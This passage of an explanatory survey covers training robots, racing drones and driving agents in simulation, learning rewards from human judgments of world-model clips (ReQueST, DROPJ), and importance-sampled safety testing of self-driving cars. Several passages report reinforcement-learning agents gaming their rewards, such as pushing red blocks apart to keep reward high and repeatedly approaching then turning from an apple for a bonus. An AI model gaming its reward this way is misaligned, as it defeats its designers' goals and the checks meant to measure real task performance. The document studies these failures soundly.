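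On a wet vinyl sheet, a policy trained with fixed friction fell in 3 of 10 trials and one trained with varied friction fell in none, although both slipped when walking backwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that varying friction helps. If the two policies were equally likely to fall, the fixed-friction policy would have all three falls about one time in ten. Ten trials without a fall also can't rule out a fall rate of about one in four, because the earlier formula for unseen faults, (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, gives p = 0.26.

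The second test took place in an indoor copy of the Moon's surface. On the flat part, a policy trained without randomization did about as well as the others. When the robot had to walk across the side of a slope, it fell in 9 of 10 trials with that policy. With the policy trained with varied friction, it fell in some trials and succeeded in others. Neither policy had been trained on slopes.

A third policy, trained on simulated slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed the slope or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to stop because falling was penalised. A count of falls alone would have missed these incomplete crossings.

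These results show that policies that perform similarly on easy ground can differ greatly on harder ground, so demonstrations on a few surfaces are a poor substitute for repeated trials. The results don't give a success rate for humanoids, which have only two legs to balance on.

### Where the human time went

Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, run it on the robot, find and correct an error in the simulator, and train again until the policy is reliable. The correction may involve measuring a delay, as Wang and colleagues did, or fitting part of the simulator to recorded data, as in the drone racing described in the next section.

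The reward also needs repeated work. ANYmal's early policies walked but sometimes dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so Rudin and colleagues had to adjust the weights of their nine reward terms before they had a policy fit for the real robot. This is much like the loop in ICPL, where people watched finished policies and a language model rewrote the reward, except that here the engineers did both.

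Seo and colleagues don't report how many cycles they went through or how many hours the work took. One of the few counts of attempts is in a student thesis, *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (Spraggett, 2023). Spraggett trained about 4,000 simulated copies of a 50-centimetre humanoid, which took 49 minutes to learn to kick a ball and 74 to learn to walk. But designing the reward took 33 experiments for the kick and 6 for the walk. If every kicking experiment had run for the full 49 minutes, they would have taken about 27 hours of computing, not counting the time Spraggett spent studying each result and deciding what to change.

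The first successful policy kicked hard but reached the target only 20% of the time. Spraggett added penalties for inaccurate kicks and for moving too far forward afterwards, but some were so strict that the kicks became weak, so he relaxed them. The final policy was 90% accurate in simulation, with the ball moving at 1.3 metres per second instead of 1.5.

Spraggett reports that the policies failed to transfer to the real world, even after retraining with randomization. His procedure moved them first to a second simulator, Webots, so they may have failed before reaching the physical robot. Fast training and many rounds of reward design did not produce a usable soccer player.

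Quick training is still valuable because it lets engineers try more ideas in a day, but it speeds up only one part of the cycle. Suppose each round takes 10 hours of training and 4 hours of testing and corrections. Cutting training to 15 minutes makes training 40 times faster, but the whole round only about 3.3 times faster, because testing and corrections still take 4 hours.

Further savings have to come from the engineers' work. Zakka and colleagues designed mjlab to spare researchers from building simulation software, so they can concentrate on rewards, the order in which robots face harder tasks, and improving policies. They also report that AI coding agents wrote several recent additions to mjlab from start to finish. The agents can check this code by running automatic tests, but a new reward or a corrected simulator still needs a trial on the real robot.

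## A racing drone trained in simulation against human champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel Labs built Swift, an autonomous racing drone. The last correction to Swift's simulator needed about 50 seconds of recorded real flight. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races took place in an airport hangar in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

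In this sport, pilots wear headsets that show live video from their drones, and steer through gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. The Zurich track had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. All the drones had the same shape and motors, and the pilots' drones carried ballast to match the weight of Swift's computer and tracking camera.

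### Separate systems for seeing and steering

Swift's perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and tilt. It tracks visual features from one camera image to the next and combines them with readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the image, and the system compares them with a map of the track to work out the drone's position.

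The control policy is a small network that receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's estimated state, 12 for the corners of the next gate and 4 for its previous action. It outputs the total thrust and a rotation speed for each of three axes, the same commands that human pilots give. The policy never receives an image, so the simulator doesn't have to draw any.

As with the walking humanoids, a formula supplied the reward, so the judging time was zero:

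reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash penalty

The progress term is proportional to how much closer the drone has moved to the next gate since the previous step. The view term is highest when the camera points at the gate, which helps the perception system keep track of the drone's position. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt.

### 100 million steps in 50 minutes

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 100 simulated drones at once. Training took 50 minutes for 100 million steps, or about 33,000 steps a second, on a workstation with one consumer graphics card.

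The paper reports simulated experience in steps, not hours. If we assume, for illustration, that each step lasted a hundredth of a second, the drones would have collected about 278 hours of flight, and each copy would have run at about 3.3 times real time.

A policy trained only in this simulator would have flown poorly on the real track, because the simulated drone didn't move exactly like the real one and the policy had practised with perfect information about its position. In real flight, motion blur makes the perception system lose visual features, so its estimates can drift badly.

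### Using real flight to measure the simulator's errors

Kaufmann and colleagues corrected the simulator in four steps:

1. They flew the simulation-trained policy on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with external equipment, told the policy where it was.
2. During those flights, they also recorded what the onboard perception system estimated.
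3. They fitted models of the differences between simulation and reality, called residual models.
4. They added these models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The dynamics model corrects how the simulated drone accelerates:

corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + a_res(s, c)

Here, s is the drone's state, c is the commanded thrust, and a_res is the average error at the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. Suppose that at those moments the real drone accelerated by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m/s² less than the simulator predicted. The simulator then subtracts the average, 1.0 m/s², from its predicted acceleration whenever the drone is in a similar state.

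The drone's perception errors vary even when it repeats the same manoeuvre, so an average would model them poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues instead used Gaussian processes, which estimate a range of likely errors for each state. During the extra training, the simulator drew different errors from that range, so the policy could learn to allow for them.

The method works with so little real data because the simulator already had most of the physics right, so the real flights only had to show where it was wrong. At the assumed rate, 50 seconds of flight is 5,000 steps, which is one 20,000th of the original training and far too little to learn racing by trial and error. All the extra practice took place in simulation and would have taken about 10 minutes at the original speed.

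The 50-second figure leaves out other real-world data. Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted their model of air resistance to motion-capture recordings, including some from the race track, and had used flight logs to model the battery and motors. An engineer starting with a new drone would need much more data than three flights provide.

The corrections also apply only to conditions like those in the recordings. Retraining changes how the policy flies, so the drone may reach states the recordings don't cover. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors again with the corrected policy and retrained it a second time. In simulation, the two versions' lap times differed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of retraining was enough for this track.

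### Policies trained without the correction

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the value of the correction by comparing Swift's policy with three alternatives. One was trained in the idealized simulator and another with domain randomization, the method used for the humanoids. The third was a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path.

Swift's policy and the three alternatives all completed the track under ideal simulated conditions. With more realistic aerodynamics or perception errors, none of the alternatives completed a lap, while Swift's policy finished every time with only slightly slower laps. The alternatives did better when they also had access to the model of perception errors, but only Swift's policy reliably completed the track.

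The experiment favours Swift, because the perception errors in the test came from the same model Swift had trained with. The experiment shows that ignoring such errors can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that residual models are the only solution. A drone trained with domain randomization later won a real competition.

### Fifteen wins and ten losses

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
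|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Swift won most of its races against each pilot, but the margins were small. It won 15 of 25 races overall, and it would have won at least that many about one time in five if it and the pilots had been evenly matched. The results are good evidence that Swift raced at champion level, but only weak evidence that it was better than the champions.

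Swift was faster over a clean run. Its best three-lap race was half a second quicker than the best human time, set by Vanover, and its single-lap advantage was 0.16 seconds. It took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average and flew tighter turns. Part of this advantage came from the equipment. Swift responded to sensor readings in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and had motion sensors that the pilots lacked. However, the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.

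Of Swift's ten losses, four came after it hit its opponent, four after it hit a gate, and only two because it was slower. The policy receives no information about the other drone, so it flies the same way whether it is winning or losing, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift used only its onboard sensors in the races, which probably also slowed it. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that drones using motion capture at the 2022 Zurich event were significantly faster than the expert pilots.

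Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. They had not trained Swift to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots carry on if the drone can still fly. The perception system also relies on the track looking as it did during training, so a change in lighting can make it fail.

### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The Zurich researchers had chosen their own hardware and course, according to heise online's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race*. Teams had much less control at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and an IMU, and banned external positioning systems and precise measurement of the track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) gives the length of the main course as 170 metres.

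MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, won both the time trial and the knockout tournament against humans. It beat three former world champions, according to *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, an announcement by MAVLab, the laboratory that built it.

The heats were a poor test of relative speed. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone finished two laps in 17.18 seconds in its first heat and 16.59 in its second, but gives no finishing time for either opponent, or for either side in the final. A heat between two semi-final losers allows a more direct comparison because both drones finished. The AI team PlatonAir took 19.14 seconds and the human pilot Killian Rousseau took 19.71.

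Without motion capture, Bahnam and colleagues could not measure perception errors as the Zurich team had. They fitted the simulator's physical properties to recorded flights, then varied most of them by 40% or more during training. MonoRace reached a top speed of 28 metres per second, so this approach can work in very fast flight, even though the randomized policy failed in the Zurich comparison. The fastest policy trained with narrower ranges for some properties, down to 15%, which fits the earlier point that wide randomization makes policies cautious.

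The Delft team still used real flights to measure errors, in this case in the angle of the camera, which could shift after a crash or repair. They flew a lap with one of their safer policies. A program then used the map of the track to calculate where the gates should have appeared in each image and compared this with where the perception system had found them:

overlap = area shared by the two outlines ÷ total area they cover

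On one real flight, adjusting the assumed camera angles 40 times raised the average overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. The gates served as the reference, as motion capture had in Zurich.

### What the simulator predicted and what it missed

Simulated flights predicted MonoRace's real completion times well but were less useful for predicting crashes. Each competition policy completed about 90% of 100 simulated flights. On the real track, the most reliable policy succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, but the one that won the time trial succeeded in only 5 of 7.

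The likely reason is that the simulator didn't accurately model errors in the drone's estimate of its position. Co-author Guido de Croon told Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training used a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator that ran really fast". Leaving out vision saved computing time, but it also made a high success rate in simulation weak evidence of reliability.

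Both crashes of the time-trial policy happened when acceleration and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's range of 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity. The sensor then gave very inaccurate readings, which corrupted the position estimate. Bahnam and colleagues changed the program to use the acceleration predicted by its physics model whenever the sensor's reading differed too much from the prediction. The next three flights succeeded, but three successes in a row would happen one time in eight even if half of all flights still crashed.

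### The 2026 rematch and the remaining limits

A human won the next championship, in January 2026. MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing, the team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

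Kim often let the AI drone lead in the early races and flew cautiously behind it, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. This worked when the AI drone crashed. With the score at 4–4, the AI drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said Kim had recovered from a fall of his own. She added that unfamiliar lighting can disrupt the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make the AI drone lose control.

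One of the fastest teams in 2026 therefore still had problems with recovery and lighting, the two limits that Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023, but there are signs of progress with vision. The Delft team trained its gate detector mostly on artificial images with varied colours, brightness and blur, and its drone once completed the track with half of its camera images corrupted.

Racing near other drones also remains difficult. MonoRace had no way to detect them, and in 2025 it flew into another team's drone and came third in the four-drone race. MAVLab won the main multi-drone race in 2026, but only one drone finished a four-drone race at the same event, according to Khaleej Times. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper from the Technology Innovation Institute, lists mixed races between humans and robots as one of the field's open problems.

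Onboard sensing has improved the most. Swift needed motion capture to prepare for its races, while MonoRace used a single camera and no motion capture at any stage.

There is much less evidence of progress on unfamiliar tracks. Live Science reports that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues describe using a map of the gates to estimate the drone's position. They also trained its policies for the competition track, and its vision depends on the gates being rectangular. The building and the drone were new to the team, but the policies didn't have to work out the route.

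Some developers are now trying to remove the need for a ready-made map. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a Czech team whose drones map their surroundings as they fly. The team reached the top ten in a contest that began with thousands of entrants, all using the same model of drone, with a single camera.

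## Judging imagined clips: ReQueST and DROPJ

Swift's developers could start from a simulator and correct it with a few real flights. But many tasks have no simulator good enough to start from, and practising them in the real world would be dangerous, since a car learning by trial and error, for example, would have to hit posts to learn to avoid them.

One approach is to learn the simulator from recordings. This learned simulator, called a world model, is usually a neural network that predicts the next image from recent images and the next action. Feeding each prediction back in produces an imagined clip, which can show a crash without a real one. People judge these clips, and a reward model learns the goal from their answers before the agent acts in the real environment.

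Learning the goal this way causes no accidents, but they can still happen earlier, while people make the recordings, or later, when the agent starts work. A claim of safe training may cover only the stage when the agent learns the goal.

### How ReQueST makes a clip worth judging

The 2017 method took its clips from the agent's practice, so people could judge only situations the agent had already reached. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which composes clips from scratch. It searches for the clip τ with the highest value of

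J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) estimates how useful a judgment of the clip would be, p(τ) is the probability the world model gives the clip, and λ sets the weight given to realism. Suppose clip A has a usefulness of 5 and a log probability of −20, while clip B has 3 and −4. With λ = 0, the search picks A. With λ = 0.2, A scores 5 − 4 = 1 and B scores 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the search picks the more realistic B.

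ReQueST uses four versions of J, and makes a separate clip for each. They favour:

- disagreement among several reward models
- high predicted reward, which can expose reward exploitation before the agent is running
- low predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger
- difference from the clips already judged

The person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, the program retrains the reward models, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

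Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple map, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training, but on the trap's side of the map in the test. The first high-reward clips showed places beyond the goal, because the reward model wrongly predicted that reward would keep increasing in that direction. Labelling those places neutral corrected the mistake. The finished agent never entered the trap, while agents trained only on places they had visited failed 75% of the time.

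This is good evidence for asking about places the agent hasn't been, but it is weak evidence about world models, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the map's movement rule by hand. They also set λ to zero, so a question could show the agent jumping from its starting point to anywhere on the map. Scripted teachers gave all the answers. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

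Car Racing, a video game seen from above, did use a learned model, but the search produced incomprehensible clips even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real image and limit it to futures that were possible under the model. With those limits, ReQueST beat the methods that used judgments of real driving only. The low-reward clips mattered most, because they showed the car leaving the road, which was otherwise rare in the training data.

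### Human judges and a cliff edge

Reddy and colleagues made their recordings by letting an agent act at random, which would be dangerous with a real car. DeepMind (2019), in its announcement of ReQueST, suggested safe expert demonstrations as another source. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) then used recordings and judgments from hired contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*.

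The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through its own camera and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring such arenas, with instructions to stay safe. They produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each.

Judging the 700 clips took another 10 hours, although each clip lasted less than a second and together they ran for under 10 minutes. A contractor drew a curve under each clip instead of comparing clips. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. The recordings took 16 times as much human time as the judging.

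For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of which were mistakes contractors made while recording. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random.

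A second version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. The reward signal depended on the distance between two red blocks, so an agent could keep the reward high for the rest of an episode by pushing them apart. The ordinary agent did this and hardly performed the task. ReQueST's agent took its goal from the contractors' curves and was the only one that could do the task, although it still touched the blocks at times.

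The count of falls leaves out the risk from tuning the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues chose its settings by testing the agent in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be an option in the real world, where every test could end in a fall.

The agent was also far too slow to control a real machine. It had no trained policy and chose its actions by model predictive control. For each plan, it imagined 128 possible futures of 100 steps each, carried out the start of the best one, then planned again. With 50 computers sharing the work, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes.

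People had judged closeness to an apple, so an agent that followed their curves exactly would have stopped beside one. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when the agent ate an apple and the apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, and then looking back to do it again. This exploitation came from the one part of the reward that the researchers had written by hand, not from the human judgments.

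### DROPJ: a person drives inside the model

Searching for informative clips takes a lot of computing. When Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, rebuilt ReQueST for Car Racing, each 50-step clip took over three minutes to make. Their own method, DROPJ, has a person make the clips by driving inside the world model. It has four steps:

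1. Learn the model. The researchers played 600 episodes of the game, mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes. One network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 32 from the driver's action. Training took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.
2. Drive inside it. A person watches the predicted images on a screen and steers with the arrow keys, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds take 5 minutes.
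3. Judge the clips. The program cuts random pairs of 20-step clips from these drives. The person answers whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.
4. Plan. The program imagines 15 sequences of actions, each 15 steps long, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first 4 steps in the game, looks at the new image and plans again.

Kazantzidis and colleagues call the answers to the safety questions a justification, meaning the reason for a preference. DROPJ uses them to change the two weights that the 2017 method gave each comparison. If only one clip is safe, it gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.25. If both are unsafe, the pair counts as a tie.

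The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this matters. A predicted preference of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in summed reward of

ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.1

The comparison between a faster clip and a slower one stops pushing their rewards apart once the faster clip's reward is 1.1 higher. When a safe clip is compared with an unsafe one, the weights are 1 and 0. No finite difference in reward is large enough to match those weights, so training keeps widening the gap.

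Kazantzidis and colleagues show that safety answers change the reward model more than other answers do, and twice as much when its prediction is 50:50. They present this as a proof that reward models trained this way put safety first. The larger effect makes safer driving more likely but can't guarantee it, since the car's behaviour also depends on the world model and the planner.

### An hour of judging in Car Racing

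A very small number of real people gave the answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe an original labeller and one new labeller, who answered the DROPJ questions again as a check. The table gives the human time that went into the best model for each method. "Labels" are ReQueST's ratings of good, unsafe or neutral.

| Source of the clips | Answers | Judging time | Time to make the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
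| ReQueST's search | 3,675 labels | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of computing |
| Person driving in the model | 2,205 labels | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |
| Person driving in the model | 500 comparisons | 62 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |
| Person driving in the model (DROPJ) | 500 comparisons with safety reasons | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |

Driving inside the model clearly saved time. It also gave higher game scores than ReQueST's search, though the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.06).

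After 20 minutes of judging, comparisons produced considerably better scores than labels. Comparisons alone did not clearly reduce the time the car spent on grass, but adding safety reasons did from about 300 questions onwards. The car trained with safety reasons slowed down for turns, where cars trained with the other methods sometimes slid onto the grass or spun out. Slowing down lowered its score, and comparisons without safety reasons scored best among the methods using human answers.

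Each result comes from ten drives with the best model of its kind. The differences in grass driving were statistically significant, but ten drives with one model can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The second labeller's answers give some evidence about this variation, because the car trained on them never touched the grass and scored about as well as the first labeller's car.

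The two labellers also agreed closely on safety. They disagreed on 6 of 293 questions where at least one clip was unsafe and both people answered, and on 22 of 97 where both clips were safe. Agreement on safety matters more, because DROPJ tolerates mistakes about style much better than mistakes about safety. It still drove well after the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but broke down when more than 15% of the safety answers were wrong.

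By "deployment", Kazantzidis and colleagues mean driving in the original video game, and they list a laboratory robot as a next step. They report no unsafe steps during training, compared with about 50,000 steps on grass for ordinary reinforcement learning. But that count excludes the recordings, which deliberately included unsafe driving. Rahtz and colleagues counted their contractors' accidental falls, so the two safety records are not comparable.

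In DROPJ, an hour of judging covered only 5 minutes of imagined driving, whereas the backflip involved more practice than judging. The 500 pairs contain 20,000 steps, drawn from drives totaling about 10,000 steps, so each step appeared in two clips on average. Most of the simulated experience comes later, when the planner generates about 56 imagined steps that nobody sees for every step it takes in the game.

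The results were more mixed when the researchers added potholes and other cars. The person now drove for 30 minutes inside the model and answered 1,500 questions, which took nearly four hours at 9 seconds each. Changing the weights could make the car better at avoiding one hazard, but often made it worse at avoiding another. When collisions with cars counted for less, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions knocked it into them. Giving safety reasons more weight than ordinary preferences, which had worked well on grass, reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with grass and potholes.

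### When the planner believes a mistake

A world model is least reliable in situations that its recordings rarely cover. The planner makes this worse, because it chooses the imagined future with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction may be high because the model is wrong. If the recordings contain no collisions, for example, the model may predict that a car can drive through a barrier, and the planner may then choose that route as a shortcut.

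Searching more widely gives the planner more chances to find such an error. Suppose, for illustration, that each imagined future independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous but looking best because of the model's errors. With DROPJ's 15 futures, the chance of at least one such future is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. With the 128 that Rahtz and colleagues used, it is 72%. Any planner that trusts its model completely has this problem.

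Reddy and colleagues met a version of this problem when their search through the Car Racing model kept producing incomprehensible clips. A person labelling clips can skip one like that, but nobody is there to reject a nonsensical plan once the car is driving. In DROPJ, both labellers skipped 172 of 600 questions, some because the model had imagined things that made no sense and others because the right answer was unclear. Skipping keeps bad answers out of the reward model but leaves it with less guidance in the situations the world model handles worst.

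Rahtz and colleagues saw apples appear and disappear in the model's predictions, and long predictions turned into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were out of view at the start, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. More recordings improved the predictions, but the gains levelled off at around 100,000, so they suspected that the network's design was the main limit.

Dangerous states are often missing from the recordings because careful people avoid them. To test whether this matters, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model and collected new judgments. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, probably because the judges had penalised getting close to the edge, so the model didn't need to show a fall, only the edge.

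That works only if there is some sign of danger beforehand. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the grip opens. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead. Kazantzidis and colleagues similarly suggest driving a vehicle gently into foam barriers. Both ideas depend on the model generalizing from harmless accidents to serious ones, which neither group tested.

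Cutting DROPJ's recorded episodes from 600 to 25 lowered the car's score only slightly, and the car still mostly avoided the grass, even though the world model could barely generate a turn. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive. The result with 25 is encouraging, but the game contains little besides road and grass, and those episodes still showed plenty of both. Colour changes were harder to handle. The car coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but did much worse when both did.

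The planner's limits also offer some protection against prediction errors. DROPJ considers only simple manoeuvres, such as turning and then driving straight, and checks the game's actual image every 4 steps, so an error has little time to grow. But it looks only about half a second ahead. A car on a real road would need to plan much further ahead, which would give errors more time to grow.

Large video models could fill some of the gaps in the recordings. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in 2025, was trained on over a million hours of video and then needed further training on recordings of robots. That much video presumably includes many falls and collisions that no robot's owner would want to stage. It doesn't show which motor commands led to them, so the robot recordings are still necessary. Kazantzidis and colleagues expect that a few new examples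 could adapt a world model to small changes in its surroundings, and they cite V-JEPA 2 as a sign that this works at large scale.

V-JEPA 2 also predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of a picture. A planner can use that summary, but a person can't judge it, so DROPJ's third step would need another network to turn the summaries into images. If that network invented or left out a detail, the images could mislead the judge, as the flat camera image did with the gripper.

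## Testing self-driving cars in accelerated simulation

Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring a self-driving car's death rate takes an enormous amount of driving. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

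The rule of three, applied here to miles instead of clips, gives 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest version of the test because it assumes a perfect record. The table shows the distances for harder questions and for more common events.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
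|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

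Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale, and listed simulation among the methods that could help. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and engineers can repeat the same situation after every software change. Kalra and Paddock also warned that some uncertainty would remain whatever method was used.

### Sampling dangerous situations more often

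Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so running the simulator faster is an inefficient way to find crashes. A simulator that generates detailed camera images may also run no faster than real time. At that speed, simulating 275 million miles would take a thousand copies running in parallel 15 months.

The alternative is to sample dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur and then correct for it, as Uesato and colleagues did with their falling humanoid. On the road, the danger often comes from another driver. The estimate, which statisticians call importance sampling, is

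crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ crash(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is everything that happens on simulated trip i, and crash(xᵢ) is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of xᵢ in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is 2 crashes per million trips, so ordinary traffic would take 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes. A test that stages the cut-in on half its trips produces 100 crashes in 10,000 trips. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's frequency in ordinary traffic divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, which matches the true rate of 2 per million.

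This works only if q is above zero for every way the car could crash. If the test never includes a stopped truck, the estimate leaves out crashes into stopped trucks. P must also be right. If drivers actually cut in on one trip in 2,000, the true rate is 10 per million, and the estimate is five times too low.

### Teaching simulated drivers to cause trouble

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to decide when the surrounding drivers should create danger. The researchers first used recordings of ordinary driving to build a traffic model that gave each surrounding car a probability for every manoeuvre it might make. At critical moments, the network then set the probability that one car would do something dangerous, while the other cars behaved normally.

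The weight for a whole trip is the product of many small ratios, one for each step:

weight = Π (probability in ordinary traffic ÷ probability in the test)

If the test changed every car's behaviour at every step, these products would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. Normal behaviour contributes a ratio of 1, so the products vary less when the test intervenes only rarely.

Training such a network is difficult because almost every step of driving is irrelevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues discarded the steps in which no manoeuvre could noticeably change the chance of a crash and joined up the rest. This removed at least 99.7% of the steps in their highway experiments. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, it made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data, but it learned when trained only on the steps that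 were kept.

The basic test was a 400-metre trip on a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the tested car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million trips. Measuring that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million trips. In the staged traffic, the car crashed once in about 310 trips. After weighting, the estimated rate agreed with the one from ordinary traffic. Reaching the same precision took 91,000 trips, about 2,100 times fewer.

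The saving was similar in other settings. It ranged from about 940 times for 25-kilometre highway trips to 2,300 times for short trips on three lanes, and was about 2,400 times for a copy of a busy German roundabout. The same staged traffic also worked for a second driving program without retraining, which matters if more than one developer is to use the test.

In one version of the method, the network learned only from trips that it had selected itself, and the test underestimated the crash rate. Once the network stopped trying a manoeuvre, it got no more data on whether that manoeuvre caused crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule, which staged a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

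They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that staged traffic gives the same average result as their ordinary simulated traffic. They argue that the ordinary traffic represents the real world because it comes from real driving data. That is a reasonable starting point, but the thousandfold saving isn't evidence for it, since the staged and ordinary traffic use the same model. The model also covers only other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out things like weather.

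Feng and colleagues then put a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The surrounding cars existed only in the simulator, so the Lincoln could "crash" into them without damage. It received their positions by radio and reacted to them. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on a highway loop and 117 on an urban track. With ordinary traffic, each would have taken more than 20 million tests, over 100,000 times as many.

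These are the most impressive savings in the study, but the track results are weaker evidence about public roads than they appear. To keep the work manageable, Feng and colleagues replaced the traffic model built from recordings with a simpler one. The car's steering and brakes were real, which removes one large source of error, but the crash rates still apply to simplified traffic.

### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days

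Developers can also train driving policies in simulated traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that researchers at Apple trained without any human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days.

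That is about 360,000 times faster than real time, but this is the total across all the simulated road users, not the speed of a single copy.

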